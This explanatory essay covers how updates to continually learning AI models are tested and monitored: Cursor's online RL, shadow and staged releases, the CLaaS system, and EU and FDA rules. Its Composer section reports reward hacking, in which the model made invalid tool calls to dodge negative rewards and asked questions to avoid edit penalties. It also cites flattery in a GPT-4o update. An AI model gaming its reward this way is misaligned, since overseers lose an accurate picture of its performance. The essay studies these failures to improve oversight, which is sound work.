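Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training signal with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

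0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to make a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The post, published in September 2025, does not describe any regression test before a version reaches users.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. These totals could hide a loss in one area, because users can't reject a suggestion that never appears. For example, if Tab stopped making suggestions in a rare programming language where users had accepted 30% of them, and the acceptance rate was higher elsewhere, the overall rate would rise.

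Jackson and colleagues run each new version of Cursor's Composer model through several evaluation suites, including the company's own CursorBench, and deploy it if they find no significant regressions. They do not state a margin for acceptable loss, so a small suite could miss a real loss. One version every five hours could mean about 1,750 releases a year. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

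The post also describes two faults that training introduced. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. The training software originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking a question is often the right response, so a reviewer reading one conversation might see nothing wrong. Cursor was monitoring live use, saw the share of responses with edits falling, and changed the reward.

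A release check can also have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open system for learning from programmers' reactions, recommends deploying a new model if its acceptance rate is higher than the old one's. The model was trained to increase that same rate, so the test would not detect other behaviors that got worse in exchange for the increase.

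### Which failures become public

The cases above show that some kinds of damage got past some checks, but not how often updates cause damage, because companies choose what to publish and damage that nobody notices goes unreported. A company that has disclosed no regressions may have had none, kept them private, or not looked for them.

Damage that is easy to recognize is also probably overrepresented among the disclosed cases. Flattery and goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, so many people could notice them. If an update destroyed a skill used in only one request in 10,000, the few affected users might assume that the model had never had it. Even a user who remembers a better answer usually can't tell whether the difference came from a change to the weights, a change to the prompt, or chance.

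### What live traffic can detect

Operators can use live traffic to look for damage that their test suites miss. In shadow running, the updated model receives copies of real requests, including unusual ones that nobody thought to test, but users see only the old model's answers.

The table shows how long an operator would have to wait for a 95% chance that the updated model fails at least once. These times hold if every request goes to both models and failures are independent.

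| Requests per day | Failure in 1 of 100 requests | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one active user) | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 10,000 (a small service) | 43 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 400 million (Cursor's Tab) | under a second | 6 seconds | 11 minutes |

If the operator copies only 1% of requests, each failure takes 100 times as long to appear. In a model that adapts to one person, even a moderately rare failure would therefore take years to appear. At Tab's scale, the failure occurs almost immediately, but someone still has to recognize it among millions of ordinary answers. Comparing the two models' answers helps only if the failure looks different from harmless rewording. Shadow running also cannot show how users would react to the new answers.

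During shadow running, an updated policy for a vehicle or robot chooses actions but does not carry them out. Tesla has described running driving software in customers' cars without letting it steer. If the updated policy would steer slightly too far to the right at every step, each choice looks almost correct because the driver or the old policy keeps the car in its lane. Shadow running therefore cannot reveal the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to address.

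In a staged release, the updated model acts for only a small share of users at first. The operator compares their complaints, takeovers or other signals with those of users who still have the old model. If 10% of conversations normally contain a dissatisfied reply, the operator needs about 140,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change the size of Composer's 3.13%.

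Narrow damage is much harder to detect in an average. Suppose an update doubles dissatisfaction from 10% to 20%, but only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 1,000. Overall dissatisfaction rises by 0.01 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 140 million conversations with each model. An operator who knew which kind was affected could examine it separately and would need only about 200 examples from each model, which would turn up in roughly 200,000 conversations per model.

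Vehicles provide fewer events to count. If drivers take over once every 1,000 kilometers and an update doubles that rate, the operator needs about 23,000 kilometers of driving with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Takeover counts also leave out faults that drivers tolerate or do not see.

Automatic rollback restores the old model when a monitored signal crosses a threshold. This shortens people's exposure to a fault, but only if the fault affects the signal. A threshold for thumbs-down ratings would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since users in the A/B test liked the model. The threshold also has to allow for the extra false alarms that come from checking the signal every hour.

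Harm can also appear after a release stage has ended. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A five-hour stage can reveal crashes and common errors, but not dependence that develops over weeks.

### Retention in a system that learns while serving

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that improves a language model while people use it. An inference server answers requests and saves the conversations, with their rewards, in a buffer. Once the buffer contains 32 examples, a second process starts training an adapter on random batches from it, and the server loads the new weights without stopping. The published procedure includes no regression test before the new weights are loaded.

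Fallah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. In each scenario, the model had to follow several rules while another model tried up to three times to make it break them. A program checked the answers. The table compares three training methods with putting earlier feedback in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | Scenarios in which the model kept the rules at the end | Forgetting (points) |
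|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2% | – |
| Feedback in the prompt | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The best method, self-distillation, trains the model to match the token probabilities of a slowly changing copy of itself that also sees the checker's feedback. Forgetting on a group is the model's best score on that group at any checkpoint since it trained on it, minus its final score. This difference is averaged over the first four groups.

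Measuring forgetting from the best of several scores overstates it, because some of the best scores are lucky. If an unchanged model had a 25% chance of passing each scenario, and each score came from one pass through 20 scenarios, this measure would still show almost 9 points of forgetting, about as much as it shows for the prompt method. The real noise is probably smaller, because a model tends to pass or fail the same scenarios each time. Still, the advantage of training over the prompt method is much clearer in the final scores than in the forgetting scores.

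All five groups test the same kind of task, so these results do not show whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as mathematics or translation. Reusing old conversations helped only up to a point. With REINFORCE++, the final score rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when conversations could stay in the buffer for 25 updates instead of one, but training collapsed when they could stay for 50. An operator who enabled CLaaS without a release check could load a collapsed model into a live service.

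### What EU law requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

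Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*) makes an exception for changes that result from learning, which do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them by the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs, and to address such feedback loops. Training a model on answers written by an earlier version could create such a loop.

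The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026. It left both paragraphs unchanged but delayed the high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

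These rules will not apply directly to many of the systems discussed so far. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because it learns from users. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moves machinery, including industrial robots, to the part of the Act that already covered cars and relies on each sector's own legislation. Articles 15 and 43 do not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a product in that part.

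Where Article 43(4) does apply, it does not require a test after each update. A provider cannot predict what users will correct, so it can plan only the permitted kinds of change and their limits. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, explains that changes from online learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, so the provider needs a way to detect when the system exceeds them. That could be a check on every update, but Article 43(4) also seems to allow periodic monitoring, even though the Oxford Martin essay's objection to old evaluations applies from the first update.

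Providers also have considerable freedom in setting the limits. CERRE points out that they can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and for recruitment software they carry out that assessment themselves. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Its guidance on post-release monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

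An update can stay within its plan and still make another system less reliable. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to set the alarm threshold for monitoring them afterward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system was validated on the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable, and an audit of the updated model alone would miss this.

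### Change control plans for US medical devices

US law comes closer to requiring a check on each update, but only for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new submission for each one.

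The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends that a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer should not release a modification that fails them. The third part assesses the modifications' benefits and risks, including how one modification might affect another. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

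A manufacturer that follows such a plan has to test each modification before releasing it, but the plan defines what counts as a modification and could treat a month of pooled corrections as a single modification. The guidance consists of recommendations, but the approved plan limits which changes the manufacturer can make without returning to the FDA.

The acceptance criteria cover only what the manufacturer and the FDA thought to list. This matters less for a device that detects one disease than for a general assistant, because the device has fewer behaviors that an update could damage. But its sensitivity could still fall for a rare group of patients while its overall sensitivity stays within the limit. Detecting this requires enough new cases with confirmed diagnoses from each important group. A manufacturer might collect them for an update every few months, but is unlikely to do so after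 every correction by a doctor.
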